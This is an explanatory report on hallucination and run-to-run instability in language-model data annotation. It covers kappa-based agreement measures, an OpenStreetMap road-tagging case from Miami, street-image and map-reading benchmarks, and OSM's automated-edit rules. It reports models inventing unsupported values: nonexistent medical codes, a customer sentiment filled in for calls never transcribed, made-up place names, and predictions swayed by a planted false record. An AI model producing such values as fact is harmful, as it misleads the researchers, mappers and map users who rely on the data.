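# Hallucination and run-to-run variation as limits on data annotation by language models

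## Labelling data with a language model: terms and measures

Data annotation means assigning a label or an attribute value to an item, such as a topic to a newspaper article, a diagnosis code to a hospital note, or a surface type to a road on a map. Research assistants and paid crowd workers used to do most of this work. Since 2023, many researchers and companies have used large language models instead, which are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Often nobody reads the output before it goes into a dataset. Two faults limit this use. A model can hallucinate, which means it returns a value that is false or that nothing in the source supports. It can also return different labels for the same item on different runs, even though the user has changed nothing. These faults are easy to confuse, and a check that catches one can miss the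 other.

### From instruction to label

An annotation project starts from a codebook, the document that defines each category, gives examples and sets rules for hard cases. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) describe one such project in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. Students tell a simple chatbot what they plan to study in the coming week, and the researcher wants to score how specific each goal is as 0, 1 or 2. The scoring rules go into the system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every request, and the dialogue goes into the user prompt. A short script sends a request for each dialogue in a spreadsheet and stores the reply. The script also fixes a few settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, but Fang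 and colleagues warn that results can still vary slightly between runs.

A request to the model can contain one item or a batch of several. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tried both when they had models label tweets for offensive language and hate speech. In one version, each request held a single tweet and the model replied with a pair of codes. In another, each request held six numbered tweets and the model replied with six pairs, some with a confidence score attached to each code. Batching is cheaper because the instructions are sent once for six tweets, but each tweet then becomes part of the context in which the model labels the other five.

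A language model replies in text, but a dataset needs a value, so the script needs a parser, which is code that turns the reply into a label. In the student example, the model might return "two" or a sentence with a 2 in it, and the sample reply that Fang and colleagues print gives five numbered observations before the score. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) used simple string matching. Its parser searched each reply for the permitted labels and, where the prompt asked for a label, counted the reply as compliant if it found exactly one. The models tested, which date from 2023, did not always give a permitted label. PaLM2 often refused to classify news headlines, and it returned "negative" on a scale that offered only "very negative" and "somewhat negative". Falcon7b, given a comment to mark as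 toxic or not, returned a list of words from "trump2020" to "trump2026".

Many services now offer structured output, which makes the reply follow a schema that lists the fields, their types and the values each may take. This removes much of the parsing trouble, but not all. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports full compliance on some tasks and 86 percent on one that asked for eleven weights summing to 1. The team tried enforcing the schema but gave up because the model sometimes emitted newline characters until it hit the length limit.

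How the parser handles an unusable reply is a research decision, because each rule affects the data differently. *SynthAVE* (2026), on product data, records unusable replies as UNKNOWN. UNKNOWN is also a legitimate answer in that task, so only the logs show whether the reply was unusable or the model could not tell. *Do we still need Human Annotators?* (2025) describes a script that asks again up to ten times and then records an empty label. In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), the software replaces an invalid label with the most similar valid one if the similarity passes a threshold, which means it records a label that the model never produced.

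*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) did much to popularise data annotation by language models. The researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo the codebooks they had written for their research assistants and had it label 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing, one tweet per request. The model's accuracy, meaning its agreement with trained annotators, exceeded that of crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. However, they scored accuracy only on texts where two trained annotators had agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest items. Each label cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. A year later, in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) called the field "an academic Wild West", with wide use and no settled standards.

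### What counts as a hallucinated value

For annotation, it is more useful to define a hallucination narrowly, as a value that the model outputs as fact although it is false, absent from the source, or missing from the permitted code list. In practice, these three failures differ in where a person would have to look to catch them. The word covers too much in ordinary use. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026), a primer on data extraction, defines it as "an incorrect or unsupported output", which would include every mistake a model can make.

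A code that does not exist is the easiest hallucination to catch. SNOMED CT is a clinical vocabulary that gives each medical concept a long numeric identifier, which a language model generates token by token instead of choosing from a list. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2) code hospital discharge summaries. Without a retrieval step to supply candidate codes, 11 to 19 percent of all the codes the models returned were not in the current US release. Counting each distinct code once, the share was 19 to 55 percent, because most invented codes appear only a few times. SNOMED identifiers end in a check digit computed from the preceding digits, and in most test settings more than 99 percent of the hallucinated codes had the wrong one.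 Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival system, and they relabelled the test data partly with their own product, so their accuracy comparison favours it, as they acknowledge. This bias does not affect the count of nonexistent codes, which is based on the official release.

A lookup table can eliminate such codes, and giving the model a list to choose from nearly does. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) found that invented codes fell close to zero in most of 33 models when a search engine supplied the candidates. Neither measure prevents the model from choosing a listed value that the source text doesn't support. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) wrote 20 customer-support tickets with realistic details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but with the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. The form had a required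 field for the customer's sentiment, and GPT-5.5 filled it on all 20 tickets, reporting for instance that the customer was "frustrated". That is a valid entry and may even have been correct, but the ticket gave no way to tell. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for document extraction, counts it as a hallucination when the model returns a value for a field that is empty in the reference, and as an omission when the model returns no value for a field that has one in the reference.

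A model can also recall false facts from its training. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested what three models retain about public figures. Their answers on gender were almost always right, but their answers on whether the person was alive matched the database Wikidata only 95 to 97 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in Wikidata. Others are to be expected from a model whose training ended on a certain date. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists facts that have become outdated as a separate source of error. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether each politician named in a set of articles is still living. One article does not mention it, and the model returns "living" for someone who died last spring. The code list permits that value and the article does not contradict it, so only an outside record can show that it is false.

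Recalled values can also be a problem when they are true. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) deliberately altered facts in the input and told models to use only that input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama4-Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. This is an error if the task is to transcribe the document, but a correction if the task is to compile a list of battles. An annotation project has to decide whether such values are errors before it can count hallucinations.

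None of this covers the ordinary case in which a model and a person read the same text and label a borderline item differently. In the student rubric, a plan to read "all the materials" for Friday's tutorial scores 1, and a plan to read all five articles assigned on the course site scores 2. A plan to "read the assigned articles" falls somewhere between. If a model gives it 2 and an expert gives it 1, they disagree about the rule. All the evidence is in the text, and the model has invented nothing. Törnberg notes that such cases almost always exist and that some subjectivity is inevitable. A clearer codebook can settle many of them, but rewriting the sentiment categories will not recover the content of a call that nobody transcribed.

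Published hallucination rates do not always follow this boundary. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025), for example, separates codes that do not exist from valid codes given to a patient who does not have the condition, but counts both as hallucination. The second group must include simple misreadings of ambiguous notes. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for models that behave alike.

### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

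Any of these errors, including misjudgements, may occur on every run or only on some. Most datasets come from a single run, so we can ask two separate questions about each recorded label, whether it is correct and whether the same request would produce it again. For example, a street that has working lamps might be labelled five times, with the first run's label going into the dataset.

| Recorded label | Four further runs | Case |
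|---|---|---|
| lit | lit, lit, lit, lit | right and stable |
| lit | lit, unlit, lit, lit | right but unstable |
| unlit | lit, lit, unlit, lit | wrong but unstable |
| unlit | unlit, unlit, unlit, unlit | wrong and stable |

Repeating the run exposes both unstable rows but not the last one, which looks as consistent as the first to anyone who has not been to the street.

A little arithmetic shows that this is not a matter of running too few repeats. Suppose there are two possible labels, the runs are independent, and each run returns the correct label with probability $p$. Two runs then disagree with probability

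$$2p(1-p),$$

and $k$ runs all agree with probability $p^k + (1-p)^k$. Both expressions stay the same when $p$ and $1-p$ change places. An item that the model labels correctly 98 percent of the time and an item that it labels correctly 2 percent of the time will each pass five repeats without a single disagreement about 90 percent of the time. An item at $p = 0.5$ will pass only about 6 percent of the time, so repetition is quite good at finding the coin tosses. Further runs give a sharper estimate of how lopsided the model's choice is. They carry no information about which side is correct, and that has to come from outside the model: from the source document, a reference label or a visit to the street.

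The same reasoning explains why a low temperature can make a dataset look more reliable than it is. If the correct label has probability 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6, a model at temperature 1 errs on 60 percent of runs, and repetition will usually reveal the problem. At temperature 0 the model returns the wrong label on nearly every run, so repetition no longer reveals it. Gilardi and colleagues found that average agreement between two runs across their tasks rose from 91 percent at temperature 1 to 97 percent at 0.2. They recommended the lower setting because it did not seem to reduce accuracy. That is reasonable advice, but accuracy on the relevance tasks was still only 59 to 83 percent, and many of those errors presumably recurred on every run. Across their data, agreement and accuracy had a modest positive correlation of 0.36.

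### Four criteria

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sorts these concerns into four criteria. Reiter and colleagues have since matched each criterion with the comparison that tests it.

Validity is whether the labels measure the intended concept. A model that labels roads from photographs might label a road "lit" because the picture was taken in bright sun, and a vague codebook makes this kind of substitution more likely. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, describe a model that scores business texts on fluency or promotional language instead of what the researcher wanted to measure. Rothschild and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for the other measures, since a high score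 on the wrong concept has no clear meaning.

Performance is the agreement of a model's labels with reference labels, which usually come from people. The task force wants researchers to choose the metric and the acceptable threshold before they use the model. Reference labels contain errors too, and Törnberg points out that when coders and the model disagree, the model's reading is sometimes better. If trained people agree only moderately with each other, it would be odd to expect a model to agree almost perfectly with any one of them.

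Reliability is how closely a model's labels agree across repeated runs of one fixed setup. The task force uses the word somewhat more broadly, to include drift over months. In its example, a model classifies survey answers every week, the mix of categories slowly shifts, and an analyst mistakes this for a change in public opinion. A silent update by the provider is hard to classify under these definitions, because the model has changed even though the user has changed nothing.

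Sensitivity to task design is how much the labels change when the researcher makes a different reasonable choice, such as rewording the prompt, sending six items per request instead of one, reordering the questions, or using another model. Some papers call this reliability. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, compares labels across 20 rewordings of a prompt and calls the result inter-prompt *reliability*. Camuffo and colleagues refer to cross-prompt and cross-model reliability as well as reliability within a single setup. In the task force's terms, all of these except reliability within a single setup are sensitivity, so "high reliability" in a paper may refer to either.

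The distinction is useful because changing the design can change a wrong label that stays the same however many times an identical run is repeated. If a road is labelled "unlit" on every run of one prompt and "lit" on every run of an equally sensible one, at least one of the labels is wrong, though again the model's output cannot show which.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels coincide. For $N$ items with labels $a_i$ in one set and $b_i$ in the other,

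$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = b_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The weakness of this measure is that two sets can agree often by accident when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_{k} p_k\, q_k,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of items that receive label $k$ in each set. $P_e$ is the agreement one would expect if each set kept its own mix of labels but scattered them over the items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

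Suppose two runs label the same 100 roads as lit or unlit.

| | Run 2: lit | Run 2: unlit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: lit | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Run 1: unlit | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The runs agree on 90 roads, so $P_o = 0.90$. Each run marks 85 percent of the roads as lit, so chance agreement is $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} = \frac{0.155}{0.255} \approx 0.61.$$

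The drop from 0.90 to 0.61 reflects a difference that would matter to a user of the map, since a third of the roads labelled unlit in one run were labelled lit in the other. Each run found 15 unlit roads, and only 10 were the same. If the 90 agreements had been split evenly between the two labels, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80, with the same number of roads changing label.

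Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more runs by averaging agreement over every pair of runs on each item. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, and on ordered or numeric scales it can give more weight to disagreements between labels that are further apart.

The same formulas measure reliability when they compare one run with another, and performance when they compare a run with reference labels. Törnberg's warning about accuracy applies to performance. If 90 percent of roads are lit, a model that labels every road "lit" has an accuracy of 90 percent, but its kappa against the reference labels is 0. Such a model would also agree with itself on every run, but kappa between its runs would be undefined, because chance agreement would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. This is probably why Reiter and colleagues could compute run-to-run kappa for only 166 of their 168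 combinations of model, task design and label type.

With seven models, 3,000 tweets and three runs of each setup, the median Fleiss' kappa between runs was 0.91. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between different task designs for the same model, and 0.54 against the majority label of the human annotators. The two statistics estimate chance agreement slightly differently, so the gaps between them are not exact, but for all seven models agreement was highest between runs, lower between task designs and lowest with the human labels.

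## A worked case: road attributes for OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit. It records attributes as tags, which are key-value pairs. For example, highway=residential marks a residential street, and lit=yes marks a road with street lamps. Adding tags by hand is slow, and street photographs show much of what a mapper needs, so a model that turned photographs into tags could save a lot of work. Researchers tried this in Miami in 2023 with models that are now obsolete. Their experiment is still a useful example because it is small and well documented, and because its scores look quite different when compared with what a trivial guess would have achieved.

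### The Miami experiment

Juhász, Mooney and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as a mapping assistant*, took 94 roads near Downtown Miami that already had a road class in OpenStreetMap. They matched each road to at least one photograph from Mapillary, a collection of street-level images that volunteers upload. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model they wanted to test, worked only with text, so two undergraduates and BLIP-2, a model that describes images, put the photographs into words. Each wrote a caption and answered five questions: who mainly uses the road, how many lanes it has, what its surface is, whether it is one-way, and whether the photograph shows any street lights. The researchers gave them no guidelines, so that knowledge of the map's conventions would not influence the answers.

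The researchers then pasted each description into a prompt that asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the most suitable tags and told it to leave out the one-way and lighting tags if the answer was no or not applicable. The prompt had four versions. The first contained only the description, the second added that the photograph was taken near Downtown Miami, the third instead added a list of objects that Mapillary's software had detected (traffic lights, signs and so on), and the fourth added both. With three describers and four versions, each road received 12 suggestions.

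Mappers often disagree about whether a road is, say, primary or secondary. The stricter score therefore counts a suggestion as correct if it matches the road's current class or any class it had earlier in its editing history. By that measure, the percentages of correct suggestions were:

| Prompt | BLIP-2 | Student 1 | Student 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.4 | 37.2 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
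| With location | 24.5 | 46.8 | 34.0 | 35.1 |
| With detected objects | 27.7 | 47.9 | 39.4 | 38.3 |
| With both | 30.9 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 42.9 |

The looser score groups similar classes. For example, primary, secondary and tertiary roads all count as main roads, so a mix-up between them is not scored as an error.

| Prompt | BLIP-2 | Student 1 | Student 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.5 | 54.3 | 41.5 | 40.4 |
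| With location | 35.1 | 64.9 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| With detected objects | 29.8 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 51.4 |
| With both | 43.6 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 59.9 |

Juhász and colleagues conclude that extra context and more detailed descriptions both help. The tables support the conclusion about context for all three describers, but the one about detail is less well supported. Student 1's captions averaged 37 words, Student 2's 11 and BLIP-2's 9, yet Student 2 scored far above BLIP-2 and, with the fullest prompt, above Student 1, so length can't fully explain the scores. BLIP-2's captions were also generic ("a city street with tall buildings in the background"), which may matter more than their length.

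For street lighting, the researchers used the prompts with detected objects. The map already had lit=yes on 24 of the 94 roads. This is how many roads GPT-3.5-turbo tagged as lit:

| | BLIP-2 | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 24 roads already tagged lit=yes | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Of the other 70 roads | 58 | 61 | 44 |

The paper presents the second row as tags that may be missing from the map. Of those extra roads, 59 appeared with at least two describers and 36 with all three.

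### What a trivial guess would score

Of the 94 roads, 81 are main roads, so a program that answered "main road" every time, without any photograph, would be right 86 percent of the time. The paper does not make this calculation, and its best grouped result is 70.2 percent. It also does not give the number of roads in each exact class. But the 81 main roads are split among three classes, so the most common class must have at least 27 roads, and always choosing it would be right at least 29 percent of the time. Three of the four BLIP-2 results are below 29 percent.

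A program that labels every road a main road would be useless to a mapper, and its kappa would be zero. A model with lower accuracy could be more useful if it identified the footways. But this sample has only 13 roads outside the main group, so it could hardly show this.

The lopsided sample also suggests another explanation for the gain from context. With BLIP-2's descriptions and the baseline prompt, only 24 suggestions fell in the right group, so at least 57 of the 81 main roads got a tag from another group, probably residential in most cases. Any hint that pushes the model towards busier classes, such as "Near Downtown Miami" or a list with traffic lights in it, will raise the score on such a sample. Juhász and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up regional tagging habits, but it may instead have become more likely to call any road primary. Results broken down by class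 would help distinguish these explanations.

The lighting result has a different problem because a missing tag in OpenStreetMap does not mean "no". A road without a lit tag may be unlit, or nobody may have checked. Other attributes have the same gap. In February 2026, the OpenStreetMap newsletter weeklyOSM (2026) listed a proposal for the tag bicycle_parking=absent, which would let mappers record that a shop or station has no bicycle parking. Without such a value, a place confirmed to have no parking looks the same in the data as one nobody has checked.

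The extra lit tags could therefore be inventions or real gaps in the map. With BLIP-2's descriptions, the model tagged 73 roads as lit, and 15 of them matched the map. Between 21 percent and all of those 73 tags are right, depending on how many of the roads without a lit tag on the map are actually lit. The published counts don't narrow that range, and nobody reports checking the streets themselves. Downtown streets usually have lamps, so many of the extra tags are probably true. Oddly, though, BLIP-2's descriptions led to a lit tag on a smaller share of the roads known to be lit (63 percent) than of the rest (83 percent). Only Student 2's descriptions produced the tag clearly more often on the roads known to be lit (92 percent, against 63 percent of the rest).

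It is also unclear whether a wrong lit tag would come from a student who mistook a traffic signal for a street lamp or from GPT-3.5-turbo, which mostly had to copy the describer's answer about street lights from the prompt. The tag is more likely to be correct on the 36 roads where all three describers' answers led to it, but all three looked at the same photographs and could have made the same mistake. The model was also instructed to omit the tag when the answer was no or not applicable, so a missing tag could mean either, and the new data has the same ambiguity as the map.

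Juhász and colleagues list hallucination and ChatGPT's non-deterministic answers among the limitations of their study, but they measure neither. For each road, they report one suggestion per combination of describer and prompt, 12 in all, so readers can't calculate reliability or separate run-to-run variation from the effects of changing the describer or prompt. This affects the smaller findings most. Adding the location raised the exact-class score by 4.3 points on average, or about four roads per describer, and a second run of the same prompts might have changed the score by as much.

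### Street photographs since 2023

Current vision-language models, which take images as well as text, no longer need a separate text description of each image. For example, *Streetscape Analysis with Generative AI (SAGAI)*, a 2025 workflow, takes streets from OpenStreetMap, fetches Google Street View images and uses the model LLaVA to score them. Using the photograph directly removes one source of error, but a study still needs a sensible baseline and a reliable reference.

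The missing baseline in Miami was normal for the field. Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, reviewed 33 studies that predict building attributes from street images. About half reported any baseline, and none compared the model with a guess from location or from neighbouring labels. Tan then made that comparison for seven attributes with three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash. Some of the results, in percent:

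| Attribute | Three models, image only | Best guess without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage, Beijing (balanced accuracy) | 50–55 | 72, from nearby road photographs' labels |
| Kerb ramp present, Seattle | 53–76 | 78, from the city's register |
| Building type | 72–77 | 59, from the most common type |
| Floors within one, buildings of 1–4 floors | 86–92 | 59, from nearby buildings |
| Floors within one, buildings of 15 or more | 3–22 | 17–18, from nearby buildings |

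Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on damaged and undamaged roads, so always answering "no damage" scores 50. The models nearly did that, and found only 5 to 24 percent of the damage. Tan chose small, cheap models, so a stronger one might well do better. For tall buildings, though, the roof is often outside the photograph, and no model can count floors that the photograph doesn't show. The photographs clearly helped with building type and with low buildings. Their advantage for floor counts grew by about 5.7 points with each doubling of the distance to the nearest building with a floor tag.

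Tan also added a false record to the prompt, worded like an entry in an official register, and the predictions usually moved towards it. On road damage, GPT-4o-mini followed the false record for almost every photograph, and Qwen3.5 Flash followed it for 42 percent. For floor counts, Gemini and Qwen relied on the record most for tall buildings, where the photographs showed the least evidence. This is awkward for mapping, because including existing tags is an obvious way to improve a prompt.

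Tan ran fixed prompts at temperature 0 and did not test reliability. The best evidence on reliability comes from a study in Seoul, *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues, 2026). The team photographed sidewalks at 514 points, measured their usable width and slopes, and graded the pavement from A to E. They then asked four models each question about each image 30 times.

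For width and slope, the team took the range that held roughly the middle 90 percent of the 30 answers. If the spread of answers reflected the model's real uncertainty, this range would contain the measured value about 90 percent of the time, but it did so only 17 to 47 percent of the time. Where the answers agreed most closely, the range missed the measured value for up to 96 percent of images. That figure can include small errors, since a model that answers "2.0 metres" 30 times misses a true width of 2.1. Even so, close agreement between runs did not indicate accuracy. The team dropped a Claude model after a pilot on ten images because its answers did not vary at all and their method needs variation.

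Lieu and colleagues then corrected the ranges with a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose the model's answers for an image run from $L$ to $U$. On a set of images with known measurements, one finds the correction $q$ for which

$$[L - q,\; U + q]$$

contains the measured value about 90 percent of the time, and then applies the same $q$ to new images. The corrected ranges reached 90 percent coverage for every model and attribute. But they were wide. For width, the best model's range extended about 1.0 metre on either side of its midpoint, while Korean guidelines require 2.0 metres, or 1.5 where space is tight. A sidewalk with a midpoint of 2.5 metres could really be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5, so the range doesn't settle whether it passes the general standard. For pavement condition, three of the four models needed to include all five grades, which says nothing about the pavement.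 All four models also overestimated width, which for a wheelchair user is the worse direction in which to err.

Some street attributes have no measurable value to check against. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, compared seven models' judgements of 100 Montreal street scenes with those of 12 residents. The models tended to agree with the residents on questions where the residents agreed with each other. They also chose "Not applicable" at different rates from the residents for overall impression, which is a reason to report abstention separately from error.

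### Remembering places and reading maps

A model that can't find the answer in a photograph may fall back on what it has learned about the place. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of knowledge in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, GeoHaluBench, separates fabrication (inventing a place, or a relation between places), omission (denying one that exists) and attribute confusion (giving a real place the wrong length, area or category). It has 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city, built from OpenStreetMap and Foursquare data. In one, the model must pick a point of interest in Beijing from an invented café, a real library and "none of the other options". Choosing the café counts as fabrication, and choosing "none" counts as omission.

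Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of the 19 models on the Beijing questions, scoring 50 percent overall, against 36 percent for random choice. GPT-4o scored 44 percent, and two models did worse than chance. On attribute questions, which are closest to tagging, the best scores were 54 percent, against 27 percent for chance. These scores don't measure how often a model would invent tags in practice, because the questions force a choice and supply no source. The scores also seem to depend partly on answering habits, since a Qwen model with half a billion parameters came within a point of GPT-4o but probably knows much less about Beijing.

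Omissions were more common than Wang and colleagues expected, which they take as a sign that models lack knowledge more than they make things up. When they added the option "Cannot Determine", models that used it often tended to fall in the rankings, because accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer. That incentive is one explanation of why models guess. Extra training with geographic facts raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 35 to 49 percent on the version with this option, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by about five points. All seven models that the team compared across cities did best on New York, and accuracy was lower in less documented regions, where mappers have most to gain from automation.

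Other researchers have tested whether models can read a drawn map. Roberts, Lüddecke and colleagues (2023) found in *Charting New Territories* that GPT-4V, the best model they tried, could name only 6 of 16 islands and water bodies from a map. In *CartoMapQA*, Ung, Legaspi and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 2,251 questions about OpenStreetMap maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at recognising map features, identified 82 percent of point symbols but only 41 percent of line styles, which OpenStreetMap uses to draw roads.

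Ung and colleagues also checked half of the wrong answers that two of the models gave when listing named places of one type. With the evidence in view, each model invented a place only once or twice. Far more often, it misread a label, or read the label correctly but mistook a restaurant for a fast-food outlet. In *Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing* (2025), GPT-4o wrote captions with OpenStreetMap maps as input. It hallucinated more when the maps showed street names, probably because slanted text is hard to read, and less when the maps were sharper. Maps without any labels produced the fewest hallucinations but also the vaguest captions.

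Newer models read maps better. In *MapReason-OSM*, Venkatanarayanan and Isaac (2026) tested seven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on maps of ten US city centres. Five were perfect at telling apart two places with the same name, and on one-way streets the models found a legal route 78 to 98 percent of the time. But when asked which marked point had the shortest total road distance to a set of destinations, every model scored between 17 and 21 percent, close to chance. The benchmark is deliberately hard on models that judge by eye, because it leaves out cases where the straight-line answer is also right.

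Venkatanarayanan and Isaac also showed each model the same markers at two zoom levels. Even for the most consistent model, agreement between the two answers averaged only about 73 percent. The user chooses the zoom level, so the disagreement is mainly due to sensitivity to task design, though some of it may be run-to-run variation.

### How errors travel through a shared map

A wrong tag in OpenStreetMap reaches everyone who uses the map at that spot, whereas a wrong label in a research dataset affects one study or a few. Route planners are the clearest case, because they treat the street network as a graph and use the tags to decide which edges a traveller may take. To compute a step-free route, for example, Venkatanarayanan and Isaac's program removes every edge tagged highway=steps and finds the shortest path through the rest. If someone has tagged a flight of stairs as an ordinary footway,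 the program can send a wheelchair user to the stairs and present the route as step-free. Such uses are growing. According to weeklyOSM, OpenStreetMap US has released a tagging scheme for pavements, crossings and kerbs that is meant to support accessibility routing.

Machine output can also become the reference for later machine output. OpenFACADES is a public dataset of building attributes that a commercial vision-language model generated from street photographs. For floor counts, the model received the OpenStreetMap value along with the photograph. Tan found that the released labels gave the right height band for 97 percent of buildings with 16 or more floors, but for only 79 percent of buildings with one or two. The small models, working from the image alone, were right for only 47 percent of the tall buildings. Floors should be harder to count when the roof is out of the frame, so the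 commercial model probably copied the OpenStreetMap values. Anyone who scores a new model against these labels is therefore partly measuring agreement with OpenStreetMap. A mapper who took the labels as independent confirmation of the existing tags could also mistake an old error for a verified value.

Machine-made data may be difficult to remove later because it is hard to recognise. Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, trained classifiers to tell human-drawn roads from roads that volunteers had added with AI assistance, where a person checks and corrects a machine's proposal. According to HeiGIT, the Heidelberg institute that announced the paper, the classifiers did best on purely human or purely machine-made roads and worse on real data, where people had edited both kinds. Information about when edits happened helped, but those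 patterns change quickly. The team warns of "validation-loop bias" (roughly, machine output starts to shape the checks on later machine output) and an "accountability sink" (roughly, nobody is clearly responsible for the result).

### Rules, objections and quality gates

The main argument for machine-assisted mapping is speed. The same study's conference abstract for State of the Map Europe (2025) reports that many contributors accept that it can fill in neglected areas faster. Experiments by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which organises mapping for disaster relief and development, also suggest that it is faster. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* adds that faster work is not automatically better and that much of the improvement comes when people check the output. Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* summarises a study that found the AI-generated buildings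 already on the map generally as good as their providers promise, though the models miss many buildings. Three quarters of the AI-generated buildings are in five countries, and mappers edit them less often than buildings that people drew.

Objectors worry about the loss of local knowledge, the influence of large companies and the lack of a consistent tag for machine-made data. Some also complain about invented data. In a comment on OpenStreetMap, a reviewer asked a mapper to stop using ChatGPT to make up English names for places that have none, writing that "we don't need to invent one for OSM." The reviewer accepted translations and transliterations of real names. Invented names are a particularly awkward kind of hallucination because they look like translations and people may start to use them once they are on the map.

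The project's main defence is the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated Edits code of conduct*, which predates language models. It applies to any change that the person responsible has not reviewed object by object, including imports, scripts, find-and-replace and even manual retagging "without adequate review". Anyone planning such an edit should first publish a description of it, including the exact method for choosing and changing objects, and discuss it with the affected community. The editor should start small, mark the edit with a tag such as mechanical=yes or bot=yes, and keep the data needed to undo it. Fixing obvious typos is exempt, but changing surface=chipseal to surface=asphalt is not, because that is a judgement about the road. Edits that break the rules may be quickly reverted, and following the rules does not guarantee that an edit will stay. The code is strict partly because bad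 edits become hard to undo once other people have built on them.

This definition depends on whether a person reviewed the edits. A mapper who uploaded the extra lit tags from Miami in bulk would need to document and discuss the plan first, while one who checked each road against its photograph probably would not. Most uses will fall between these two. One contributor reported on OpenStreetMap that they had made a few edits through a language-model tool, aiming to describe bulk changes in English and approve them before upload. Whether that approval counts as review depends on how closely the person reads the list of changes.

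In 2016 Matthijs Melissen argued on the project's mailing list that the rules were nearly impossible to comply with because they demanded community consensus. Ramm (2016) replied in *Automated edits code of conduct* by quoting the 2014 text, which did not require a vote but told editors to change or drop a plan that met significant objection. A small group with strong feelings can therefore stop a useful edit. Human review may also be weaker than the rules assume. HeiGIT has run an experiment with 37 student mappers in Ghana to find out whether people correct machine-made roads or simply approve them out of trust. In part of the experiment, several participants unknowingly edited the same area so that the team could compare their corrections.

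If there is more machine output than people can read, software could do some of the sorting. *Addressing GeoAI Governance* (Niroshan and Carswell, 2026) describes a prototype that checks the geometry of machine-drawn building outlines and accepts them, rejects them or passes them to a person. In Dublin it accepted 93.6 percent automatically and cut the human work by a factor of 14. The method uses no reference data, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many accepted outlines match real buildings. Niroshan and Carswell acknowledge that it also leaves tags to people. A similar check for tags could reject invalid values such as a misspelled road class, but it would accept lit=yes on an unlit street.

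## Invented values: theory and tests against known answers

When a model can't tell from a photograph whether a street has lamps, it could leave the tag out, but models often invent a value instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that training on text produces some false statements even if every training text is true, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. The first claim is a theorem whose assumptions annotation only partly meets. The second, an argument about incentives, applies to annotation rather well.

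### Recognising valid statements and producing them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give high probability to text that resembles its training data. Researchers call the result a base model. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the easier task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random errors. A base model already assigns a probability to every statement, so it can do the task without extra training by accepting statements above a threshold and rejecting the rest. If it can't separate valid statements from errors this way, it will also produce errors when it generates text.

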